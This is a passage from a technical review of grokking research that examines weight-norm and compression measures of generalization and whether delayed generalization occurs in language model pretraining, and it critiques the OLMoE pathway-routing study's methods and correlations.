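where θ is the contribution of the real feature, ‖w‖ is the overall size of the noise weights, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If θ is a tenth of ‖w‖, accuracy is 54%. It reaches 95% when θ is about 1.64 times ‖w‖. Too much weight decay holds back the real feature as well. With 400 examples, 360 noise features and a real feature of size 0.01, a λ of 0.001 was enough to keep the model from ever reaching 95%.

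This model only changes how much weight it puts on the features it was given and never learns new ones. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) lists several other models with fixed features that generalize late. By contrast, *Li₂* (Tian, 2026) analyses two-layer networks in which the output layer first fits random features and the hidden units learn useful ones later. So late generalization alone is not evidence that a circuit has formed, and a signal designed to detect new structure could miss some cases.

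### Measures that need no knowledge of the algorithm

The simplest alternative to restricted loss is the size of the weights. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) treats the delay as the time the weights take to reach a threshold size and meet a second condition on their direction. After calibration on a single setting, the method predicted the delay in 26 other runs with an average error of 17.7%, although the longest delay was 41 times the shortest. Repeated runs with identical settings differed by about 20%, so a much lower error was unlikely. In six runs, the researchers either held the size of the weights fixed or turned off weight decay. None of these runs generalized, while all three unmodified runs did.

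The threshold varies with the set-up, though. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) puts it at 49, 55 and 63 for weight decays of 3, 1 and 0.3. The threshold also rose from 42 to 67 as the modulus increased from 29 to 97. A researcher who trains many similar small networks can calibrate it, but a developer with one large pretraining run has no comparable runs to calibrate it on.

In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) measured a network's complexity by the size of the smallest file they could compress it to without changing its training loss by more than a set tolerance. They approximated each weight matrix with one of lower rank, rounded the weights, and then compressed the result with bzip2, an ordinary file-compression program. An automatic search varied the first two steps to find the smallest file.

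On addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113, complexity rose while the networks memorized and fell as they generalized. It stayed high in networks trained without regularization, which never generalized. This matches the idea that a table of answers takes more information to describe than a rule. But the fall accompanied generalization, so it is weaker evidence of an early warning signal than the long decline in restricted loss. The main results also come from networks trained with a penalty on the effective rank of their weights. Lower rank makes the compressed file smaller, so this penalty probably caused some of the fall.

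The result depends heavily on the compression method. With bzip2 alone, the curve was almost flat, because random detail left over from the starting weights and from training took up most of the file. Rounding without the low-rank step missed the rise and fall in networks trained with ordinary weight decay on addition and subtraction. The compressed sizes were also too large to guarantee anything about generalization. In theory, the gap between training and test error is at most about √(K/2n), where K is the complexity in bits and n is the number of training examples. DeMoss and colleagues trained on about 2,550 examples of addition, so a network would have to compress to less than a kilobyte for this limit to fall below 100%. None of their networks came close.

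The training loss might predict generalization much earlier, although it is not strictly an internal signal. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) used a Fourier transform to measure how strongly the loss oscillated during the first 400 steps. They compared this with accuracy on held-out equations at step 10,000 and found that the two varied in similar-looking patterns across a grid of learning rates and weight decays. Networks with certain early oscillations tended to generalize later in training.

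If the method proved reliable, a researcher could stop a run that won't generalize after 4% of the training. However, Notsawo and colleagues relied mainly on the visual similarity of the maps and did not report how often the method predicted new runs correctly. High learning rates also produced strong oscillations without generalization. A simpler explanation for the match is that the learning rate and weight decay, which the researcher already knows, affect both the oscillations and the outcome. The method also doesn't predict when a network will generalize, only whether it will.

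### Does the arithmetic case carry over to language models?

Nanda and colleagues provide some of the best evidence against applying findings about grokking directly to language model pretraining. They trained a small transformer to add random pairs of five-digit numbers. There are about ten billion such pairs, so the model almost never saw the same one twice. Training and test loss fell together, with no grokking. When they limited the data to 700 examples, test loss fell later than training loss. Two other tasks, one of which was continuing a repeated sequence, also showed grokking with 512 examples but not with fresh data, which is the case pretraining mostly resembles.

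The weight-decay explanation is also hard to apply to language model pretraining. In Boursier and colleagues' theorem, the slow drift begins after the weights have settled where the training loss no longer falls. A language model in its first pass over varied text never reaches that point, so the loss keeps changing its weights throughout the run. Even outside language, grokking can be less dramatic than it is on arithmetic, as Liu and colleagues found with images in *Omnigrok*.

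The case for a general mechanism rests on the fresh-data experiments, in which the network still learned to produce each digit of the sum in a fairly sudden step, visible as a small bump in the average loss. Nanda and colleagues suggest that this happens because a circuit has several parts, each of little use without the others. As one part improves, the others become more useful and training strengthens them faster. They expect the same of induction heads, which continue repeated text in language models. This explanation requires neither repeated data nor weight decay, so it is the more plausible candidate for pretraining, though Nanda and colleagues present it as speculation.

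There is also evidence that language models do arithmetic in a similar way. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reports wave-like features in pretrained models and shows that the models' answers depend on these features. This makes it less likely that the small network's algorithm is peculiar to small models, but it does not show that the large models learned the algorithm after a period of memorization.

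Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, looked directly for a delay between memorization and generalization. They trained models with 35 to 130 million parameters on web text for 2,000 steps and tested them on BLiMP, in which a model should give a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. For each pair of sentences, they identified the phrase that determines which one is grammatical, such as "this sketch" against "this sketches", and searched the training text for it. In the 60-million-parameter model, accuracy on pairs whose phrase occurred in the training text reached 80% between 100 and 900 steps earlier than accuracy on the other pairs. The training loss fell smoothly throughout, with no sign of this delay.

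Muckatira and colleagues found the lag in five of the six grammatical patterns that met their criteria, then left the sixth out of the main analysis. The lag did not appear in random splits of the same sizes. But random splits do not control for word frequency, and phrases that occur in a corpus probably contain more common words, which a model would learn sooner anyway. A phrase also counted as seen if it appeared at any time in the 2,000 steps, possibly after the model had begun to answer correctly. The lag is therefore good evidence that the model learns some examples of a rule before others, but weaker evidence that it memorized phrases first and found the rule later.

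The internal changes also did not fully match those in the arithmetic case. In DeMoss and colleagues' networks, the effective rank of the weights fell with generalization. Muckatira and colleagues measured the effective rank of the differences between hidden states for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and found that it rose. The results do not conflict, because they concern different quantities, but a developer cannot assume that generalization always simplifies a network's internals.

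Repeating data may make pretraining somewhat more like the arithmetic experiments. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* describes language models trained on reused text whose performance peaked, declined and then rose again. It compares the second rise to grokking but does not test whether the cause is the same. Li and colleagues argue that grokking itself occurs in OLMoE, which saw most of its text only once, but at different times for different groups of data. Muckatira and colleagues object that this work defines grokking by training loss alone, without held-out examples, and that fine-tuning before each test makes it unclear how much of the improvement came from pretraining.

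## Evidence for delayed generalization in the pretraining of OLMoE

The claim that grokking occurs in ordinary pretraining rests mostly on one experiment. In *Grokking in Pretraining?*, the conference version of their study, Li, Fan and Zhou (2026) report that OLMoE starts to answer test questions reliably hundreds of thousands of steps after its loss on a group of related training texts stops changing. OLMoE probably did keep improving at tasks after its loss on some texts had settled. But it had not memorized most of those texts in any ordinary sense, and the sudden jumps in the results come largely from how Li and colleagues chose the test questions.

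### How the experiment dates the two events

Li and colleagues used ten checkpoints at roughly equal intervals, from step 5,000 to step 1,100,000. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), another study of OLMoE, lists token counts for various steps, which imply about 4.2 million tokens per step. The first checkpoint therefore comes after 21 billion tokens and the last after 4.6 trillion, about 90% of the way through the run.

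They studied four domains: mathematics, code, commonsense questions and organic chemistry. In each, they collected 10,000 samples of pretraining text and chose a benchmark on the same subject. A training sample counts as memorized from the first checkpoint after which both of these conditions always hold:

loss(t) ≤ ε

|loss(t) − loss(last checkpoint)| ≤ δ

They set δ to 0.05 nats everywhere. The loss threshold ε differs between domains, and they adjusted it in steps of 0.1 so that 20 to 25% of the samples in each domain would qualify before the last checkpoint.

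For the benchmarks, they lightly fine-tuned each checkpoint with LoRA and recorded which questions it then answered correctly. They assigned each question to the earliest checkpoint from which the model answered it correctly at least 80% of the time, with no more than one error. They excluded questions that never met this standard.

This gave them groups of training samples and groups of test questions, each with a date. To connect the two, they used a small text-embedding model to measure how similar each training group was to each test group, on average. They then chose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They present four pairs, all from mathematics:

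| Training loss settles by step | Test answers stable by step | Reported lag (steps) | Lag in tokens | Range the true lag could lie in (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 125,000 | 120,000 | 0.5 trillion | 0–125,000 |
| 125,000 | 490,000 | 365,000 | 1.5 trillion | 245,000–485,000 |
| 245,000 | 615,000 | 370,000 | 1.6 trillion | 245,000–490,000 |
| 370,000 | 855,000 | 485,000 | 2.0 trillion | 365,000–610,000 |

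The last column follows from the gaps between checkpoints. A change dated to step 490,000 could have happened any time after step 370,000. The shortest reported lag is one interval, the smallest the design can detect, and the two middle lags are each three intervals.

Li and colleagues conclude that grokking in pretraining is local and asynchronous, meaning that different groups of data settle at different times and each has its own delay before related test questions improve. They found no single moment when most of the training data settled or most test questions became answerable. They also argue that harder data take longer both to settle and to improve related test answers, since the groups that settled later had longer lags. In all four domains, benchmark scores began to rise steadily only after many samples had met the memorization criterion, and the number of such samples was higher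 for mathematics and code than for the other two domains. This difference between domains is hard to interpret because the researchers set a separate threshold for each domain to make the final totals similar.

### What the loss criterion selects

In a robustness check on the chemistry texts, Li and colleagues varied ε from 1.5 to 2.0 nats. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 0.22 and 0.14 for the correct token, which are too low for a memorized text. At 1.5 nats per token, a model sampling from its own probabilities would reproduce a particular 32-token passage less than once in 10²⁰ attempts. Nguyen's small model had a loss of 1.11 nats on children's stories that were not in its training data, so the average unseen story would have fallen well below the threshold.

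The condition on δ makes the earliest group look even less like memorized texts. For a text to qualify at step 5,000, the model's loss on it must already be within 0.05 nats of its value 4.6 trillion tokens later, so the rest of the run changes the typical probability of a correct token by no more than about 5%. The most natural candidates are formulaic passages, which a model can predict about as well as it ever will once it has learned the common patterns of the language.

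The model had also not yet read most of the texts in this group. Muennighoff and colleagues shuffled OLMoE's corpus before each pass, so by step 5,000 the model had read a random 0.5% or so of it. Even if reading a text made it ten times as likely to qualify, the model would have read only about 5% of the texts in this group. By the dates of the other three groups, it had read about 13%, 25% and 38% of the corpus, so unread texts probably made up a large share of those groups too.

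Li and colleagues acknowledge this. They attribute low loss on unseen data to "the interpolation or composition of learned data" and distinguish it from success on new tasks. But predicting unseen text well is also a kind of generalization, so the lag is between two kinds of generalization. Calling the first kind memorization makes the result sound much closer to Power and colleagues' experiment than it is.

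A further problem is that OLMoE may never have trained on many of the commonsense samples. Li and colleagues took them from the books section of Dolma 1.7, a public corpus. Muennighoff and colleagues list seven sources for OLMoE's training data, and the only collection of books among them is Wikibooks, which contains open textbooks. If that list is complete, many of the passages may be in the training data only where a web page reproduced them. Yet 20 to 25% of the samples counted as memorized.

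A more direct test would use the order of OLMoE's training data. One could compare the model's loss on texts it had just been trained on with its loss on similar texts from later in the order. Any difference would be a fair estimate of memorization, and the loss common to both sets would reflect generalization.

### How much OLMoE could have stored

The model's size gives an independent check. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues estimated, OLMoE has a capacity of about 25 billion bits. If a good general model's loss on a text is 1.75 nats, the middle of the range of thresholds above, storing the text exactly would take about 2.5 more bits per token. At that rate, OLMoE could store about 10 billion tokens, or 0.25% of its corpus, if it stored nothing else. It processed that many tokens in its first 2,500 steps, before the first checkpoint in the experiment.

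The exact capacity is uncertain. Song and Ye used a similar method on transformers built for modular arithmetic and got only 0.785 bits per parameter, which would lower the estimate for OLMoE to about 5 billion bits. But the corpus is about 400 times even the higher estimate, so the difference hardly matters for the corpus as a whole.

The mathematics samples come from a source with 12.7 billion tokens. Storing a fifth to a quarter of that source verbatim would take up between a quarter and a third of the higher estimate of OLMoE's capacity, so capacity alone doesn't rule out that OLMoE memorized those texts. But a model is very unlikely to use so much of its capacity on a source that makes up 0.3% of its training data.

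Memorization also takes time, and Song and Ye saw a consistent delay only in models that could memorize quickly. They fitted the time needed to memorize random labels with a simple formula:

passes through the data ≈ 12.1 × e^(11.1f)

Here f is the information in the dataset divided by the model's capacity. When the data filled 2% of the capacity, memorization took about 15 passes, and at 50% it took about 3,100. OLMoE made 1.3 passes over data containing far more information than it could store. The formula describes small models on an artificial task, so the numbers do not transfer to language, but OLMoE's pretraining lacked the conditions that produced a delay in arithmetic.

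Morris and colleagues' experiments on real text also support this. They removed duplicates from web text, trained models on datasets of different sizes, and prompted each model with the first 32 tokens of a passage. Models trained on very small datasets could complete every training passage, while those trained on large datasets completed training passages at almost exactly the same rate as passages outside the training data. OLMoE may well have memorized popular passages that recur in its corpus, but these results suggest that it retained little specific to an average passage that appeared once in its training.

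### Why the test scores jump

In the four mathematics pairs, test accuracy rises sharply long after the training loss has gone flat. Both patterns follow from how Li and colleagues formed the groups. They grouped training samples by when their loss stopped changing, so the loss curve must be flat after that point. They grouped test questions by when the answers became reliable, so accuracy must be high from then on and lower before.

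This would happen even if the model learned nothing. Suppose that a model has a constant 50% chance of answering any question correctly at each of the ten checkpoints. If we select the questions it gets wrong at step 735,000 and right at the three remaining checkpoints, about one in sixteen will fit by luck alone, or 625 out of 10,000. Average accuracy on these questions will be about 50% up to step 615,000, zero at step 735,000, and 100% from step 855,000 onwards, which on a graph looks like a clear case of grokking.

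OLMoE's answers were not coin flips, and the model certainly learned during the run. In the coin-flip example, only about ten questions in 10,000 would be wrong at the first checkpoint and right at all nine others, so a large group of questions that became stable at step 125,000 would be good evidence of real learning. The sizes of the groups are therefore informative, but little can be learned from the average accuracy within each group. A simple remedy would be to sample several answers to each question, use half of them to determine when the question became stable, and plot accuracy on the other half. If ability had risen gradually, accuracy on that second half would rise gradually too.

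The pairing also introduces a bias. Li and colleagues concentrated on the training groups that settled early, because these leave more checkpoints for observing what follows, but they also leave more room for a positive lag. If nine training groups and nine test groups, one of each for every checkpoint but the last, were paired at random, the four earliest training groups would all get a later test group about 21% of the time. Because the pairing uses every date once on each side, the average lag over all nine pairs would have to be zero. The four positive lags in the table add up to 1.34 million steps, so the other five lags would have to add up to −1.34 million, which means some test groups would have become stable before their training groups settled.

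The actual number of test groups may have been different, in which case the lags need not cancel exactly. But any one-to-one pairing restricts the lags in this way, whatever the model has learned. Pairing texts and questions on similar subjects also doesn't establish that the texts helped the model answer the questions. The evidence would be more convincing if the observed lags were longer than those from many random pairings. Muckatira and colleagues made a similar comparison with random splits of their grammar questions, and they didn't use the date of success to form their groups.

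The number of test questions is also in doubt for two of the domains. Li and colleagues report 10,000 test samples for each domain, but their code benchmark, HumanEval+, consists of the 164 HumanEval problems with stricter tests, and their chemistry benchmark, the college chemistry part of MMLU, has about 100 questions. The 10,000 samples therefore cannot all be distinct questions in either domain. Removing the 10% of questions most likely to have leaked would leave about 148 programming problems and 90 chemistry questions, or at most 16 and 10 per group if they were spread evenly over nine dates. This doesn't affect the four mathematics pairs, but it greatly weakens the claim that the lag varies between domains.

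Fine-tuning could also shift the dates. Muennighoff and colleagues report that the finished OLMoE base model solved 3.0% of GSM8K problems before instruction tuning and 40.5% afterwards. Their tuning data included MetaMathQA, a set of mathematics problems that Li and colleagues also used. Li and colleagues' lighter LoRA tuning probably had a smaller effect, and they used a different mathematics test. Still, a jump in the scores might mark the first checkpoint able to benefit from the tuning.

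### Whether memorization comes first

Studies that measure memorization or generalization more directly find little support for the order implied by the phrase "from memorization to generalization". Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, used the strict definition of memorization. They chose sequences that the finished Pythia models could continue word for word for 32 tokens, and traced the loss on them back through training. By step 10,000, the one-billion-parameter model's most probable next token was already correct at more than 80% of positions in these sequences, nearly twice the rate for comparable text that the model never memorized. Its accuracy on BLiMP, the grammar test, reached its first plateau at about the same step, so verbatim memory and basic grammar were developing together.

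Part of the early progress on these sequences probably did not come from memorization either. The loss on rare sequences, which occur at most five times in the corpus, began to separate from the loss on similar unmemorized text after about 1,000 steps, less than 1% of the run. If the occurrences fell at random, the model had less than a 5% chance of having read any given one of these sequences by then. The most likely explanation is that they were easier to predict from the start, which would also have made them easier to memorize later. Eichin and colleagues had only 32 sequences in each category, so the timings are approximate.

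They also found that the model needed repetition to retain what it had memorized. For most of the run, updates from other training data tended to raise the loss on sequences that occur more than five times, and repeating those sequences lowered it again. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a model first finishes memorizing and then starts to generalize.

Transformers trained on a small artificial language learned broad word classes before finer ones, the reverse of the order usually described. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, trained one-layer transformers on strings in which four classes of 40 words always appear in the same order. Three of the classes divide into halves, and two of those divide again into quarters, with rules about which subclass can follow which. In one model, the broad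 classes appeared in the word representations by step 24,000, the halves by 69,000 and the quarters by 134,000. The average predictions of 100 further models followed the same progression.

At step 15,000, one model ranked all 40 words of the correct class above every other word but mixed up the subclasses. It gave some combinations that never occur in the training data a higher probability than some that do. So it over-generalized first and learned the restrictions later. A simple reason for this order is that the first step lowers the loss more. Narrowing the next word from the language's 170 words to the right class of 40 lowers the loss by about 1.45 nats, whereas each later halving lowers it by only 0.69. These models were extremely small, with four numbers to represent each word, and the language contained no individual facts worth memorizing. The experiment therefore shows that a transformer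 can learn the abstract pattern first, but it doesn't show what a large model does with ordinary text.

The best evidence for late generalization in single-pass training comes from a much simpler task than those in the OLMoE study. In *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained a 162-million-parameter model on 40 billion tokens of ordinary text. To test it, they joined 50 sequences of random tokens, repeated the beginning of one, and checked whether the model could complete it by copying. The training loss levelled off after about 5 billion tokens, but copying accuracy stayed low until 10 billion and surged at about 15 billion. The researchers fixed the test in advance and scored all 500 examples, so the surge did not come from selecting examples by when the model got them right.

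Even this result doesn't show a transition from memorization to generalization, because Lv and colleagues never measured whether the model had memorized anything. They advise against relying on training loss, which can hide the arrival of a single skill. They found that a useful ability can arrive when the loss has nearly stopped changing. In their runs it arrived after about 38,000 updates with both small and large batches, although the largest batches contained four times as many tokens as the smallest. In that set-up, the number of updates would have predicted the surge well without measuring anything inside the network.

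The OLMoE results support a similar but looser conclusion. Test scores kept improving after the loss on some predictable texts had settled, and they improved at different times on different subjects, which is a good reason to look for a better signal than the training loss. However, the four lags can't be used to check the timing of such a signal, because the start and end of each lag depend on how Li and colleagues sorted the data. They also measured expert routing on the same "memorized" samples, so their routing signals reflect how OLMoE processes text it could already predict about as well as it ever would.

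## Expert routing as a signal of generalization

Li and colleagues propose to replace the training loss with a record of which experts an MoE model uses. They call the sequence of experts that handles a text, layer by layer, its pathway. They hypothesize that a model first processes each text differently and later finds computations that related texts can share. Pathways for related texts should then become more alike, and each pathway should change less abruptly from layer to layer. They devised a metric for each change and found that both metrics followed test accuracy closely in OLMoE. The changes in routing are probably real, but the correlations seem to rest on four to six checkpoints each, and the changes have simpler explanations than a shift to generalization.

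### Pathway distance

Different tokens go to different experts, so even a short text can use most of the 64 experts in each of OLMoE's 16 layers. To get one pathway per text, Li and colleagues average each expert's routing weight over all the tokens. In each layer, they rank the experts by this average and keep the highest-ranked ones until their combined weight passes 0.7. They list the numbers of the experts they kept and join the lists from all the layers into a string. They compare two strings by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. The metric for a checkpoint is the average distance over many pairs of texts.

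As an example, take a model with three layers and six experts per layer, and two texts with these average weights:

| Layer | Text A | Kept for A | Text B | Kept for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | expert 3: 0.40, expert 1: 0.25, expert 5: 0.15 | 3,1,5 | expert 3: 0.45, expert 5: 0.30 | 3,5 |
| 2 | expert 2: 0.50, expert 4: 0.30 | 2,4 | expert 2: 0.40, expert 4: 0.35 | 2,4 |
| 3 | expert 6: 0.75 | 6 | expert 1: 0.72 | 1 |

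Text A needs three experts in layer 1 because the top two add up to only 0.65. The pathways are 3,1,5-2,4-6 and 3,5-2,4-1. Deleting "1," from A's pathway takes two edits, and changing the final 6 to a 1 takes one more, so the distance is 3.

The distance also depends on the order of the experts and the digits in their numbers, which have little to do with shared computation. If text B gave expert 4 slightly more weight than expert 2, its entry for the second layer would be 4,2 and the distance would rise to 5, although both texts would still use the same two experts in that layer. Experts' numbers are arbitrary, but replacing expert 3 with expert 13 takes one edit and replacing it with expert 27 takes two.

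The length of the strings matters more. When Li and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 for the same model and chemistry texts, distances rose from about 340–370 to 630–680. So if a router began concentrating its weight on fewer experts, the strings would get shorter and the distance would fall, even if the texts did not share a larger fraction of their experts.

*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) uses a measure that avoids most of these problems. For each text, it takes the smallest set of experts that accounts for a fixed share of the routing, such as 80%. The overlap between two texts is the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either. For the experts kept in the example, the overlap is 2/3 in layer 1, 1 in layer 2 and 0 in layer 3, or 0.56 on average. The numbering and order of the experts don't affect the result,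 and the division adjusts for the size of the sets. It would be easy to check whether the trend in OLMoE holds with this measure.

### Pathway consistency

A router scores an expert by multiplying the token's hidden state with a vector of weights that belongs to that expert. Li and colleagues treat this vector as a description of the expert. For each text and layer, they compute a routing embedding:

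e(layer) = Σ (routing weight of expert k) × (router vector of expert k)

They compare neighbouring layers by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For a model with L layers, pathway consistency is

C = 1 − (1/(L − 1)) × Σ [cosine between layers l and l + 1] / [largest such cosine for the text]

with a tiny constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero.

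A three-layer model has two cosines, one for each pair of neighbouring layers. If they are 0.2 and 0.4, dividing by the larger gives 0.5 and 1, the average is 0.75, and C is 0.25. If they are 0.4 and 0.8, C is still 0.25, although neighbouring layers are now much more alike. The metric therefore measures how even the transitions are across layers, and an increase in smoothness that raised every cosine by the same factor would leave it unchanged.

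The sign of the metric is also confusing. Li and colleagues note that, by their formula, a higher value means more erratic routing. Yet they describe rising values on their graphs as an improvement and report a positive correlation with test accuracy. Taken literally, this means that OLMoE's routing became more erratic as its accuracy improved, the opposite of the hypothesis. They may have plotted the average ratio without subtracting it from 1, but they don't say so. A developer who applied the published formula wouldn't know whether a rise or a fall indicates generalization.

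A better model may not have smoother routing. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, studied six finished MoE models, including OLMoE. Because the router's scores are a linear function of the hidden state, they could use linear algebra alone to split each hidden state into a part that affects the scores and a part that can't. A simple probe on the part that affects the scores predicted the top expert in the same layer about 99% of the time, but the top expert in the next layer only about 35% of the time. That part also changed far more between adjacent layers than the rest of the hidden state did. These results suggest that successful models use quite different information to route tokens in each layer, but they don't contradict the trend in OLMoE, because they concern hidden states and not router vectors.

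### The rise and fall of pathway distance

Li and colleagues tracked both metrics over the same ten checkpoints as in the lag experiment. With all four domains combined, pathway distance rose early in the run and fell later. Within each domain, for texts whose loss had settled by step 125,000 or 245,000, the distance kept falling while the loss stayed flat. Consistency, as plotted, kept rising after the loss had settled, but they showed this for different groups of texts, which settled by steps 490,000 and 615,000, leaving only six and five checkpoints, respectively.

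Their explanation is that most texts start out with nearly identical routes. The routes then diverge as the model memorizes individual texts, and the routes of related texts converge again as the model finds structure they share. On this view, training after the loss has settled is a search for a more efficient way to store the same data.

The size of the changes doesn't fit this explanation very well. The overall average stays between about 525 and 555 edits, so its lowest value is only about 5% below its highest. If texts had nearly identical routes at the start, they would be a few edits apart. Changes within single domains are larger, especially for the commonsense texts, where the distance ranges from about 480 to 580 edits.

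The trend also differs by layer. For the texts that settled by step 245,000, distance was greatest in the early layers and fell fastest there, fell less in deeper layers, and rose in the last layer. Li and colleagues suggest that the early layers settle on computations that suit many texts while the last layer stays flexible. If so, one average over all 16 layers mixes opposite trends, and a developer might learn more from the early layers alone. The distances per layer range from about 6 to 16, so their sum over 16 layers is at most 256, but the overall figure is more than 500. The per-layer distances must therefore be in a different unit, probably whole experts instead of characters.

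A simpler explanation for the rise and fall is load balancing. Without some pressure to spread tokens evenly, a router tends to send most of them to a few experts, and the others learn little. Developers therefore usually penalize uneven use during training. Mouzouni (2026), in *Three Phases of Expert Routing*, examined how the balance changed over 20 checkpoints of the same OLMoE run, using the model

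share of tokens for expert i ∝ exp(qᵢ − γ × share of tokens for expert i)

Here qᵢ is the expert's average router score, and γ measures how strongly the router avoids crowded experts. The fitted γ rose from about 14 at step 5,000 to 36–39 around steps 30,000–40,000, then fell to 8.5 by the end.

The evenness of expert use, measured by entropy on a scale where 1 is perfectly even, also rose and fell. It was 0.923 at step 5,000, reached 0.980 between steps 200,000 and 500,000, and then fell to 0.974. These values are equivalent to using roughly 46, 59, and 57 of the 64 experts equally. The final decline in that number is only about 2.5%, but the decline in overall pathway distance is also small. In the chemistry data, lowering the threshold from 0.70 to about 0.67 would reduce the distance by 30 edits, the full range of the overall average. A slight concentration of routing weight could have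 the same effect.

Mouzouni used only 50 short texts per checkpoint, and fewer at some. Mouzouni also estimated each expert's quality from the router's scores, even though the model is meant to explain the router's behaviour. The exact values of γ are therefore less reliable than the overall shape of its curve. That shape still shows that a routing measure computed without memorized texts or test questions can rise and fall during training.

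Li and colleagues tried to rule out such general causes. They measured the distance between mathematics texts and code, and found that it fluctuated with no consistent decline. This is their best evidence, because shorter pathways should have brought texts from different domains closer too. But they checked only one pair of domains. The result could also mean only that the router increasingly treated texts on the same subject alike, which a model could learn to do without getting better at solving problems.

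As another check, they correlated pathway distance with routing entropy over 141,530 pairs of texts from different checkpoints. The correlation was 0.24, so entropy explained about 6% of the variance. But most of that variance probably comes from differences between texts, whereas the trend is a change in the average between checkpoints. If differences between checkpoints make up only 6% of the variance, entropy could account for the entire trend and the correlation would still be 0.24. Comparing the average entropy and average distance at each checkpoint would be a better test.

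Routing measures change direction at such different times that a turning point in any one of them is weak evidence of a general transition. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) followed eleven OLMoE checkpoints and correlated the router's score for an expert with how strongly the expert's gate responded, where the gate controls how much of the expert's computation passes through. This correlation rose until step 20,000 and then declined. Both this peak and the peak in γ fall between Li and colleagues' first two checkpoints, which were at steps 5,000 and 125,000.

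### The correlations with test accuracy

The main argument for using pathways as a monitor is how closely they follow benchmark results. Li and colleagues compared them with the loss on training samples, a moving average of that loss, and the loss on separate validation texts. Each cell below gives the Pearson correlation with test accuracy, which measures how well a straight line fits, and then the Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the checkpoints:

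| Measure | Mathematics | Code | Commonsense | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway distance | −0.95, −0.95 | −0.93, −0.93 | −0.98, −0.97 | −0.93, −0.95 |
| Pathway consistency | 0.92, 0.95 | 0.98, 0.99 | 0.98, 0.97 | 0.99, 0.95 |
| Training loss | −0.04, −0.21 | −0.07, −0.21 | 0.64, 0.41 | 0.79, 0.95 |
| Training loss, moving average | 0.47, 0.32 | 0.25, −0.21 | 0.79, 0.67 | 0.87, 0.95 |
| Validation loss | 0.48, −0.11 | 0.55, 0.87 | −0.58, −0.46 | −0.33, −0.32 |

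The pathway metrics look far better than the losses, but the numbers of checkpoints are probably tiny. Li and colleagues don't state them, though the Spearman values give a good clue. Suppose two measures put n checkpoints in the same order, except that two checkpoints tie on one of the measures. Then

Spearman correlation = √(1 − 6/(n³ − n))

This gives 0.9487 for four checkpoints, 0.9747 for five and 0.9856 for six. To four decimals, the correlations for both pathway metrics have a magnitude of 0.9487 in mathematics and chemistry and 0.9747 in commonsense, and the correlation for consistency in code has a magnitude of 0.9856. These correlations therefore probably rest on four, five and six checkpoints respectively, but other combinations are possible, since five checkpoints with two tied pairs also give 0.9487. In code, the values for the pathway metrics fit six checkpoints and those for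 the losses fit five, so the comparison may not use the same checkpoints throughout.

Four checkpoints can easily produce correlations this high by chance. If the checkpoints were independent and the data normally distributed, a Pearson correlation of −0.947 would have a p-value of 0.053, just short of the usual standard for significance, and an approximate 95% confidence interval from −1.00 to +0.16. Successive checkpoints of one run are not independent, so the true uncertainty is greater. A high rank correlation is also weak evidence here. In the chemistry column, training loss has as strong a rank correlation with accuracy as either pathway metric, but in the wrong direction, with accuracy higher when the loss is higher. With four checkpoints and one tie, a random order would produce a rank correlation this strong, positive or negative, one time in six.

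A robustness check on the commonsense texts shows the same fragility. Li and colleagues repeated the tuning before each test with a LoRA rank of 64 instead of 32, which doubles the size of the added matrices. The pathway correlations stayed high, but the Spearman correlation for the moving average of the pretraining loss dropped from 0.67 to 0.21. The tuning can't have changed the pretraining loss, so a small change in the order of the test scores must have caused the drop.

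The losses are also weak baselines. In the comparison that Li and colleagues plotted, the validation loss varied by only about a hundredth of a nat, so there was little change for it to track. They did not test a stronger baseline, the log-probability of the correct answers to the benchmark questions.

More importantly, the correlations don't show when generalization begins. Li and colleagues included only checkpoints after accuracy in a domain had begun its sustained rise, so they needed the benchmark scores to decide where to start. After that point, almost anything that changes steadily with training will correlate with accuracy. A useful test of onset would include the earlier checkpoints and measure whether the trend in pathway distance changed before the trend in accuracy did.

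Pathway distance would also be hard to use during a run. Because it rises and then falls, the same value can occur before and after the peak, and a developer can recognize the peak only some time afterward. The groups of texts are a greater obstacle, because a text counts as memorized only if its loss stays close to its loss at the last checkpoint, which doesn't exist until training ends. A developer could compute the metrics on a fixed set of texts instead, but the published evidence for a decline within domains comes mainly from the groups.

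Some routing measures avoid this problem. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) uses the share of tokens in a fixed sample that keep the same top expert from one checkpoint to the next, which requires only the current checkpoint and the previous one. The values are comparable only between runs with the same checkpoint spacing, because a router has more time to change in 1,000 steps than in 200. The share measures how stable the routing is, and routing could stabilize long before or after the model learns a task.

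### The nanoMoE replication

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment on nanoMoE, a model with 55 million parameters that they trained on about 25 billion tokens of web text. They saved ten checkpoints, 5,000 steps apart. To get texts from one domain, they used another language model to filter 10,000 random training samples for those related to commonsense reasoning, which left 7,857. They tested the checkpoints without tuning on four multiple-choice benchmarks.

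Pathway distance again fell after the loss settled, and consistency rose. But distance is shown for two groups of texts, and the loss on one of them settled at step 45,000, when training stopped at step 50,000, so the trend for that group is based on two checkpoints.

The correlations with accuracy had absolute values between 0.8 and 1.0 for both metrics on all four benchmarks. They probably don't use all ten checkpoints either, because every Spearman value is a multiple of 0.1, as it must be with five checkpoints and no ties. With ten checkpoints and no ties, the possible values are about 0.012 apart, and most of the published ones, such as 0.8000 and 0.9000, can't occur.

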